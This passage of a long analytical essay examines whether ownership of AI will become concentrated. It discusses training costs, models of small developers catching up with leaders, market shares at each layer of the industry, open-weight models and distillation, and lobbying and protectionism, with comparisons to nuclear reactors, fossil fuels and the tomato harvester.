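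Not all of this is a cost of entry in Sutton's sense. A company with more customers needs more data centres, and it can rent out any it doesn't need. A training run has much less resale value once a rival has released something better. But a developer that has signed a long contract to pay for computing can't easily withdraw. Anthropic's securities filing, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter.

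But Anthropic's revenue has also grown very fast, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly growth slowed to 47 per cent, but even that rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. So for at least one leading developer, sales have recently grown faster than the cost of training. This doesn't show that the market has room for more firms, since Anthropic may have taken some of this revenue from rivals, and a new firm has no such revenue to draw on.

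A newcomer may also pay more for computing. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, compares costs per petabyte of data that chips move to and from memory. A firm that bought new chips in 2026, when memory was expensive, would pay about $0.174, while an established firm could keep running older chips it had already paid for at about $0.054. With the chips of 2027, the gap narrows from about threefold to about twofold. The comparison slightly overstates the newcomer's disadvantage, because an established firm that wants to expand must buy new chips as well. The gap matters most in a price war, which the established firm could survive for longer.

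*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws a very different conclusion from the same high costs. It argues that free models push prices down towards the cost of running them, so the billions spent on training never gave developers a lasting advantage. It also argues that some developers spent their investors' money on those same investors' computers, which helped to hide the problem. If this is right, model developers will struggle to become monopolists, but there is much less reason to think the same of the companies that own the computers. And if nobody can recover the cost of training, Sutton's theory implies fewer developers, unless somebody pays for models out of another business, as Meta did when it gave away its Llama models while earning its money from advertising.

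### The argument that small budgets will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the fullest case against lasting concentration. They argue that each increase in computation improves a model by less than the last, so even a developer whose spending grows exponentially will eventually have little advantage over one with a fixed budget.

Their calculation starts with two developers who each spend $1,000 on training, which was enough for a leading model in 2017. Chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. One developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. Effective computation therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. They use the scaling law

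L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is effective computation. Only the second term, the reducible error, can differ between the two developers. With their figures, the contest goes as follows.

| Years after 2017 | Leader's training budget | Small developer's reducible error | Leader's reducible error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
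| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, because the leader has almost no error left to remove. After 20 years, the leader's budget would exceed the output of the world economy, so its growth would have to slow long before then, which would help the small developer catch up.

The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the 2020 version, in which computation reduces error more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The calculation also assumes that better methods reach everybody and help developers of every size equally. But the experiments with small transformers suggested that large training runs may gain more from these methods.

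Gundlach and colleagues expect that people who only want to use a model will catch up sooner. They assume that each year the same payment buys the use of a model nine times as large as the year before. A model ten times as large typically takes a hundred times the computation to train, so these users can soon afford the best model that exists. This is a good argument that powerful AI will become cheap to use, but it has no bearing on how many firms will own it, because millions of people can rent the same company's model.

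Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. By 2025, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens scored nearly as well as the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The scores and prices came from the website Artificial Analysis, which covers commercially available models. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training computation, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive. They were also unsure whether their argument would hold for models that learn from their own attempts at tasks instead of from human text, or for contests in which a slight advantage decides the winner.

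### Advantages that shrink and advantages that grow

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, showed that the answer depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has a ceiling, such as 100 per cent on a test, both developers approach it and the gap between them closes. If it has no ceiling, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is computation. Some general measures of AI ability seem to grow with log C. On such a measure, if the leader's effective computation multiplies by b each year and the small developer's by a smaller factor a, the leader is ahead by t × log(b/a) after t years, and this gap grows forever.

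Fogelson and colleagues' best example measures one set of trends in two ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assumed that the leaders' horizon doubles every seven months from March 2023, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Their equations give these results.

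| | After 7 years | After 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time horizon | 400 hours | 1.7 million hours |
| Small developer's time horizon | 9 hours | 910 hours |
| Leader's success on four-hour tasks | 98% | Almost 100% |
| Small developer's success on four-hour tasks | 68% | 99% |

Someone who only needs help with four-hour tasks would hardly notice the leader's advantage after 14 years, but someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project would see that advantage grow every year. Fogelson and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

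Small differences in reliability explain how both can be true. A model that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without one. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, success on each step rises by less than one percentage point, but the model has the same chance of completing about 690 steps, ten times as many.

In chess, the advantage of an expensive computer depends on the opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so an expensive computer has no advantage against people, but it may keep one against other chess programs. Greater resources may also keep their advantage when a contract goes only to the best bidder, because even a tiny lead can win the whole contract.

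This fits well with Sutton's theory. Extra spending soon stops attracting customers who need only a fixed level of ability, so many firms can supply the work. But where customers will always pay for something better, firms keep raising their spending and few can follow. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect concentration in some fields and diffusion in others. They also concede that leaders may keep their best methods secret. As long as some improvements still spread, the gap between leaders and other firms will eventually close on measures with a ceiling, but it could stay wide for many years.

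### Who holds each layer in 2026

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Wells Fargo, an American bank, estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That figure excludes other kinds of AI chip, including those Google designs for itself. Nvidia depends on other companies to make its chips and the equipment used to manufacture them, and Korinek and Vipra describe several of these suppliers as near-monopolists.

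Ownership of AI chips is less concentrated than their sale. Even so, five companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and their share had been growing. All of them except Meta run large cloud businesses, so the figure is also a rough guide to concentration in cloud computing, although the companies keep some of the capacity for their own models.

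No AI developer's technical lead has lasted long, but only a handful of rich companies compete at the very top. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on people's choices between two answers. People preferred the top model's answer to that of the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic, only about 58 per cent of the time. Two years later Anthropic held the record on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI roughly tied it about a week after the record-setting model came out.

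Users switch products more slowly than rankings change. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from over 800 million a year earlier. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Both grew by about half. These figures come from the companies themselves. They can't be converted into market shares because OpenAI counts weekly users, Google counts monthly users, and many people use both products.

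Applications are the most varied layer, but many depend on the same few suppliers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used AI to extract business relationships from over 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. Their dataset links about 9,700 organisations. It shows, for example, that IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients need them, and that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all used the same company, Scale AI, to prepare training data.

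Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the relationships by hand and confirmed every detail in 45 of them. For four of the other five, they could not check the original page. The searches began with 36 model developers and used mostly English-language sources, so the dataset covers large developers best and misses private deals. Because it counts reported relationships rather than sales, it is a better guide to who depends on whom than to market share.

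### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that a few developers can control what AI costs. A customer who finds a leader's prices too high can run an open-weight model instead, or pay one of the competing companies that host it. The best of these models have stayed close to the leaders. Fogelson and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that the average lag was about three months, and Epoch AI's more recent figure is about four.

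Large companies also use Chinese models. A congressional report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that have adopted them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The report found that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. A model four months behind the best can evidently be good enough for a lot of commercial work.

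Free models still cost money to train, and large technology companies fund many of them, either directly, as Meta did, or as investors. Alibaba releases its own models and has invested in Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Free models are therefore more likely to limit the prices leading developers can charge than to increase the number of firms able to build a leading model.

Distillation makes it less expensive to catch up with a leading developer. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which saves some of the expense of working out how to produce them. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), one US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese developers has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor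 among several.

In Sutton's terms, distillation reduces F for followers but not for leaders. It can keep several firms close behind the leader, but it can't replace the leader's spending, because followers need a stronger model to learn from. It also gives leaders a reason to withhold their best models, since followers can't distil a model they can't query.

### Whether AI research now compounds the lead

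A developer with better AI can use it to build the next model. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and warn that it could let the leader draw steadily further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. Their evidence in 2024 was modest. For instance, Google had said that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code.

The evidence that the first half of the loop works is now much better. METR received access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

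Faster progress at one company increases its lead only if rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose a leader is four months ahead. If its pace doubles and the follower's doesn't, after a year it is ahead by 16 months of progress at the old pace. If both double their pace, the lead is still four months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now cover in two months.

At least one rival is speeding up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Smaller developers can also pay to use the leaders' public models for their own research, so they fall behind only to the extent that the leaders have something better in private.

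Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether a winning method leaves few owners. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. If the company is right, part of its advantage is knowledge that rivals could use. The steady lag of open-weight models offers limited reassurance, because it is measured only against models that companies have released.

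AI-assisted research is also expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only what the computing costs, but a start-up or university using its models in the same way would pay closer to the list price.

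## How established technologies gain political protection

A measure protects a technology politically if the technology would lose more ground to its rivals without that measure. A tax cut that applies equally to every source of electricity therefore protects none of them against the others.

Some rules help established suppliers even though legislators adopted them for another reason. Suppose every AI developer must pay $2 million for a safety test. A developer with sales of $1 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the test, while one with sales of $4 million would spend half. Legislators could keep the test and remove most of this advantage by exempting small developers. California's AI safety law of 2025 takes roughly this approach, placing its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. By contrast, if a subsidy exists only to keep a technology in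 use, legislators cannot remove the advantage without ending the subsidy.

### Why a few producers can outweigh millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often get their way against much larger ones. Suppose a law adds $300 million a year to electricity bills to keep an old type of power station open. Three companies own the stations and 100 million households pay the bills. Each company gains $100 million, so a $10 million lobbying campaign would be worthwhile even if one company paid for all of it. Each household loses $3 and would get that money back if others defeated the law, so it has little reason to help them.

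In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek laws that bring them money, keep out newcomers or hold back substitutes. One of his examples was the contest between railways and trucks in the 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the trains. Stigler also found that states where farmers had more trucks tended to set higher weight limits, so the users of a new technology can win in politics too if they have enough at stake.

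A technology gains defenders as it spreads. Workers depend on it for wages, towns for tax revenue, lenders for repayment and sometimes an army for its weapons. How hard they fight depends on what they would lose from a change and has little to do with their number. A miner whose house would be worth almost nothing without the mine has a strong reason to lobby, unlike a chatbot user who could switch to another one in a minute.

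### Pierson's reasons why politics is hard to reverse

Political scientists have extended Arthur's theory to laws and institutions. Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) gives four reasons to expect at least as much path dependence in politics as in markets.

People in politics mostly have to act together, which gives established organisations an advantage. Setting up a lobby or a party takes money and effort, and people prefer to join one that they expect others to join. Pierson cites a count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 had stayed above that mark for at least five decades.

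Laws also bind people who dislike them. A company can't easily opt out of a country's electricity rules, so it hires people who know the rules and buys equipment that complies with them. It then stands to lose if the rules change.

The third reason, which has no counterpart in Arthur's theory, is that a group that gains political authority can use it to change the rules in its own favour, so a small difference in power can become a large one. The weaker side may eventually stop fighting, and an observer would then see no conflict.

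Finally, politics is hard to understand. A firm that makes a bad product loses sales, but no price measures the quality of an energy policy, so mistaken beliefs about what works can last for years.

Pierson adds that the forces that correct mistakes in markets are weaker in politics. Few laws face a competitor that could replace them, politicians seldom look far past the next election, and most constitutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one. In reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, who expected investors to rescue a good technology from a bad start, he argues that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it.

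The argument about why political arrangements last is persuasive. The count of associations is weaker evidence of path dependence, since some may have survived because people still wanted what they offered. The bias against change also protects whichever rule came first, including rules an industry wants removed.

### Light-water reactors

A government can favour one design before a market exists, as happened with nuclear power. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its main rivals were gas-cooled reactors moderated by graphite, and reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

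Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines. Its submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under power from a light-water reactor in January 1955. The first full-scale civilian plant in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used the same kind of reactor. The country also had large uranium enrichment plants, built for its weapons programme. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, while several rival designs could run without it.

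In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to NEI Magazine, a trade publication. But from 1958 the US government offered loans and enriched fuel for American-designed light-water plants in Europe. From 1963 General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices. They lost a great deal of money on these plants but gained orders and experience. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969. With support from their own governments, Canada kept heavy water and Britain went on building gas-cooled reactors.

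Cowan's account of how light water reactors gained their lead is better supported than the view that they were the worse technology. Their rivals never received as much development, so nobody knows how good they could have become. Britain's experience with gas-cooled reactors also counts against the rivals, since its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, did not produce electricity until 1983.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protected the nuclear power industry from unlimited liability for accidents. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from an accident, and manufacturers were unwilling to go ahead without a limit on what they might owe. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million per accident. In the same year, a study for the government's Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion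 in property damage.

The average value of the cap depends on how likely such an accident was. If the chance was 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the damage above the cap came to ($7 billion − $560 million) / 100,000, or about $64,000 a year for each reactor. An electricity company could easily have paid that, but it could not have survived paying for an actual accident, so the cap mattered much more to the decision to build than a saving of $64,000 a year would have. Any victims would have borne the damage above the cap unless Congress later voted them more money.

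The act covered every type of reactor, so it helped nuclear power compete with coal and oil but gave light-water reactors no legal advantage over gas-cooled designs. Light-water reactors still benefited most in practice because they were the design American companies were ready to build.

This protection had limits. American utilities ordered 218 nuclear plants, according to *History of Technology Policy*, a case study of the industry's rise and fall, but later cancelled many of them as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Light-water reactors kept their lead over other reactor designs, while nuclear power as a whole lost ground to other sources of electricity.

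### Carbon lock-in and the growth of renewable energy

Fossil fuels gained most of their political protection after people had adopted them. Gregory Unruh described the sequence in *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000). Once the petrol car had become the standard design, companies built refineries and filling stations for it. Drivers formed motoring clubs, workers formed unions, and universities trained engineers for the industry. Governments then built roads. From 1956 the United States paid for its motorways largely from a tax on fuel, so more driving brought in more money for roads, which encouraged more driving.

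Unruh saw the same sequence in electricity. Regulators allowed power companies to earn a set return on their investments. At a return of 8 per cent, a company earned $80 million a year on a $1 billion power station and could earn another $80 million a year by building a second. Unlike lock-in alone, rules like this directly favour heavier use of resources, provided that regulators approve the investment and the allowed return is higher than the cost of borrowing.

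Unruh doubted that such a system would change without outside pressure, and the growth of renewable energy partly supports his view. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and wind and solar together produced 15 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Ember, an energy research group. But government policies created much of the early demand. A German law of 2000, for example, guaranteed the owners of solar panels a price for their electricity for 20 years. China later supported the factories that made panels cheap.

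Political protection can help a challenger as well as an incumbent. As in Arthur's example of two technologies, an early enough subsidy let the later technology improve until many buyers chose it without a subsidy. But cleaner sources of electricity are still far from replacing fossil fuels. Generation from fossil fuels rose in 2024 because total demand grew faster than the supply from cleaner sources. A challenger can also lose its protection before its supporters are strong enough to defend it. In July 2025 the US Congress voted to phase out tax credits for new wind and solar plants much earlier than planned.

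### Attempts to override state AI laws

In the United States, the main political fight over AI has been whether states may regulate it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. By November Republican lawmakers were trying again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

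The Federal Trade Commission has also pressured companies that comply with state laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed policy under which a company that changes its model's outputs to comply with such a law could face federal action for deceiving consumers. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the administration's main example, a law against algorithmic discrimination.

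The rivals an override would hold back are harder to identify. A law against discrimination by algorithms makes automated decisions more expensive, so removing it helps AI compete with human staff or simpler software. Among AI developers, an override may help small companies most. If complying with each state's law costs $100,000 and 20 states pass different laws, the $2 million total would be a minor expense for a company like Google but could use up a start-up's whole budget. A single national rule could therefore protect the technology while making its ownership slightly less concentrated.

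Supporters of overriding state AI laws have since had to offer more in return. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Some developers might prefer the state laws to those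 terms.

### Election spending by AI-funded groups

AI companies' executives and investors have tried to influence who writes these laws by giving money to super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes state regulation. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of the network's money, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis published in October.

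Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) gives the main figures from that analysis. Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature. He lost in June. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, though its network had recently reported $34 million in cash.

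This seems to illustrate Olson's argument well, because a handful of donors had enough at stake to pay for a campaign on that scale. But the other side also raised money, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. In November, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

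Election results are a crude measure of influence, because candidates win and lose for many reasons and a legislator may avoid AI bills for fear of becoming the next target. Still, Sledge found that the groups had changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Olson's argument works best when the public pays little attention to an issue, and heavy spending can attract attention. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to seek stricter AI rules, which President Trump could veto. The bias against change that Pierson described would then protect AI companies from new federal laws, just as it has helped protect state laws from Congress.

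### Public money and talk of a rescue

Governments have given AI companies less direct financial help than they gave the early nuclear industry, but AI companies have asked for more. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The following month its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could make borrowing to buy chips cheaper. After criticism she withdrew the word, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

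David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. This is a strong argument against rescuing one company, but it would not apply if all five got into trouble together, for example because they had all borrowed too much to build data centres. The government might then rescue the industry, and lenders who expect this can charge the whole industry lower interest rates, even without a promise of rescue.

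The clearest support for a single firm went to Intel, a chip maker that had fallen behind. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already awarded to Intel. The government helped partly because few other American companies could hope to make the most advanced chips, and officials did not want to depend on factories in Taiwan.

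The US government has favoured a small group of AI developers in its purchasing without choosing a single winner. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on computing, and the four sell competing models. The Navy's choice of light-water reactors had much more influence because there were hardly any other buyers at the time.

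### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees made the most explicit case for protecting American AI. In a report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that these models were already widely used across the American economy. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open-weight alternatives.

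Such a ban would protect American developers whatever its purpose, and the chairmen give both security and economic reasons for acting. They warn that people can strip the safeguards from a powerful model for a few thousand dollars, and that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also object that American competitors cannot match Chinese prices. If security were the only concern, the government could in principle test every model and ban the dangerous ones regardless of origin. The chairmen have a reason to judge models by origin instead, because they doubt that testing is reliable, but people can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, including the American ones the chairmen want to encourage.

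Chinese developers also have political protection. The chairmen report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. This resembles selling cheaply until customers find it hard to leave, though anyone who has downloaded a model can usually keep using that version.

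Many of the proposals would help American companies that compete with the leading closed models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the inquiry as partly about whether businesses must choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If these efforts succeed, American customers may have more domestic suppliers, even as they lose access to some foreign ones.

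The chairmen's comparison shows that wide adoption doesn't guarantee political protection. Small and rural phone companies bought equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE because it was affordable and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Many police departments and farmers were using drones from DJI, another Chinese company, when the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. Adoption made removal slow and expensive but did not protect the suppliers, who had few political allies in the United States despite their many customers there.

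### Where governments have worked against AI companies

Other decisions show that leading AI companies often fail to get what they want. A court has ordered Google to share search data with competitors, including makers of chatbots. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block a Minnesota ban on technology that makes people in photographs appear naked, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. California and New York have passed safety laws for the most powerful models, and the European Union has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

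Export controls hurt one part of the industry and help another. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. American model developers gained, because their Chinese rivals had fewer chips. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's commercial interest and the treasury's interest in revenue evidently both influenced that decision.

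Local opposition may be a more serious obstacle than any of these laws. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that developers had delayed or abandoned amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Some might have stalled anyway for lack of power or money. The people who live beside a planned data centre are a small group with a lot to lose, so Olson's argument helps explain why they can defeat some of the world's richest companies. But if new sites become hard to get, residents who want to stop the industry may end up protecting the owners of existing data centres from competition.

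### Adoption or lobbying, and whom it protects

If political protection results from adoption, it should come after many people depend on a technology, as it did with fossil fuels. But the Navy and Congress backed nuclear power before there was much of an industry to defend. AI so far falls between the two. Over a billion people use chatbots, but there is little sign that users have organised to defend them. Companies and their investors have done most of the lobbying, and rivalry with China has given politicians a reason to listen. Adoption still contributes indirectly by bringing in the revenue and investment that pay for lobbying.

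Dependence on AI could grow quickly. An office that has rebuilt its work around one system, or a county that relies on a data centre for tax revenue, has more to lose than somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a trip. If many offices and counties come to depend on AI in this way, politicians may protect it even if its developers don't campaign for protection.

The measures also differ in what they protect.

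| Measure | What it helps | Against which rivals |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy's choice of light water | One reactor design | Other reactor designs |
| Price-Anderson Act | Nuclear power in general | Coal and oil |
| Overriding state AI laws | AI in general | Human staff and simpler software |
| US government's stake in Intel | One firm | Mostly foreign chip makers |
| Barring Chinese models | A country's developers | Chinese developers |

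Only the stake in Intel directly helps a particular firm. Most of the protection for AI under discussion in late 2026 would go to a technology or to a country's whole industry, so a country could still have several competing developers. Customers elsewhere would nonetheless face concentrated ownership, because they may have to buy from American or Chinese companies under terms that either government can change.

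## Whether anyone has to intend the outcome

The last premise of the claim is that resources and control would become concentrated even if nobody intended it. The people who lobby for AI and the executives who sign its largest contracts usually know what they want, but it is unclear whether their plans make much difference.

### Four kinds of intent

There are four cases, depending on whether people intend the single steps or the whole pattern, and on whether the pattern needs that intention.

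| Case | Example | Would the pattern return with other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants even the steps | A computer worm keeps copying itself after its author has lost control of it | Yes |
| People want the steps but not the pattern | Typists and typewriter makers settle on one keyboard | Yes, though perhaps with another layout |
| Some people want the pattern, but it would arise without them | Ten firms each hope to dominate a market that can support only two | Yes, with other winners |
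| The pattern arises because people want it | In the 1920s the leading light-bulb makers agree to limit the life of their bulbs | No |

The claim depends on the second or third case. The worm is a poor model for most technologies because people choose to adopt them. A cartel like the bulb makers' would refute the claim for its own industry.

The test in the last column is to imagine other people in the same positions, with the same costs, customers and laws, and ask whether the pattern returns. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a simple example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A group is walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it does not depend on who carries out which step.

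In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who made farm machinery, installed new moulding machines at his Chicago foundry to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. The machines cost an estimated $500,000, made worse castings than the old method and cost more to run, but unskilled workers could operate them. After three years the union was gone and he abandoned the machines. The purchase depended on his intent to remove these men, since an owner on good terms with his moulders would have had no reason to buy the machines.

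Nobody can rerun the history of an industry with different people, so the evidence has to come from places where different people faced similar conditions. The answer also depends on what we hold fixed, because replacing a company's managers is a much smaller change than replacing the laws they work under.

### The tomato harvester

The political theorist Langdon Winner told McCormick's story in his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published in the *Modern Technology* issue of *Daedalus* (1980). His example of the mechanical tomato harvester is harder to classify.

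Researchers at the University of California worked on the tomato harvester from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose, doing in one pass what crews of pickers did in three or four. Ordinary tomatoes could not survive the handling, so breeders developed tougher ones, which tasted worse. The harvester lowered the cost of harvesting by about $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000.

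The machine's price and the saving per ton explain much of what followed. At a saving of $6 a ton, a $50,000 machine pays for itself after about 8,300 tons. A farm that harvests 5,000 tons a year gets its money back in 20 months, while one that harvests 500 tons needs nearly 17 years. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, but the 600 produced considerably more tomatoes than the 4,000 had. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

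Langdon Winner knew of nobody who thought the mechanical tomato harvester was the result of a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, cleared its inventors of any wish to concentrate the industry. The engineers wanted a machine that worked and the growers wanted a cheaper harvest, so the industry seems to have become more concentrated without anyone intending it.

Winner doubted that the absence of a plot settled the matter. He argued that research at America's public agricultural colleges had tended to serve large farms for many decades, giving them an advantage before any grower made a choice. A programme aimed at small farms might have looked for a cheaper machine, or one that neighbours could share, though nobody knows whether it would have found one. Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending taxes on research that helped a handful of private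 interests. The university replied that their argument would rule out all research with any practical use, and eventually won on appeal.

By the replacement test, California would probably have got a similar machine and a similar fall in the number of growers with different engineers, but perhaps not with different research priorities. Competition explains why small growers disappeared so quickly once the harvester was on sale, but not why that machine was the one on sale. Congress also played a part by ending a programme that had brought in Mexican farmworkers, which made hand-pickers harder to hire from 1965.

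Customers can choose only among AI systems that somebody has paid to develop, and a few companies pay for most of that work. Winner thought people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their early choices in place.

### Invisible-hand explanations

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the name "invisible-hand explanation" to an account of how a pattern that looks designed can arise without anyone intending it. He took the phrase "invisible hand" from Adam Smith.

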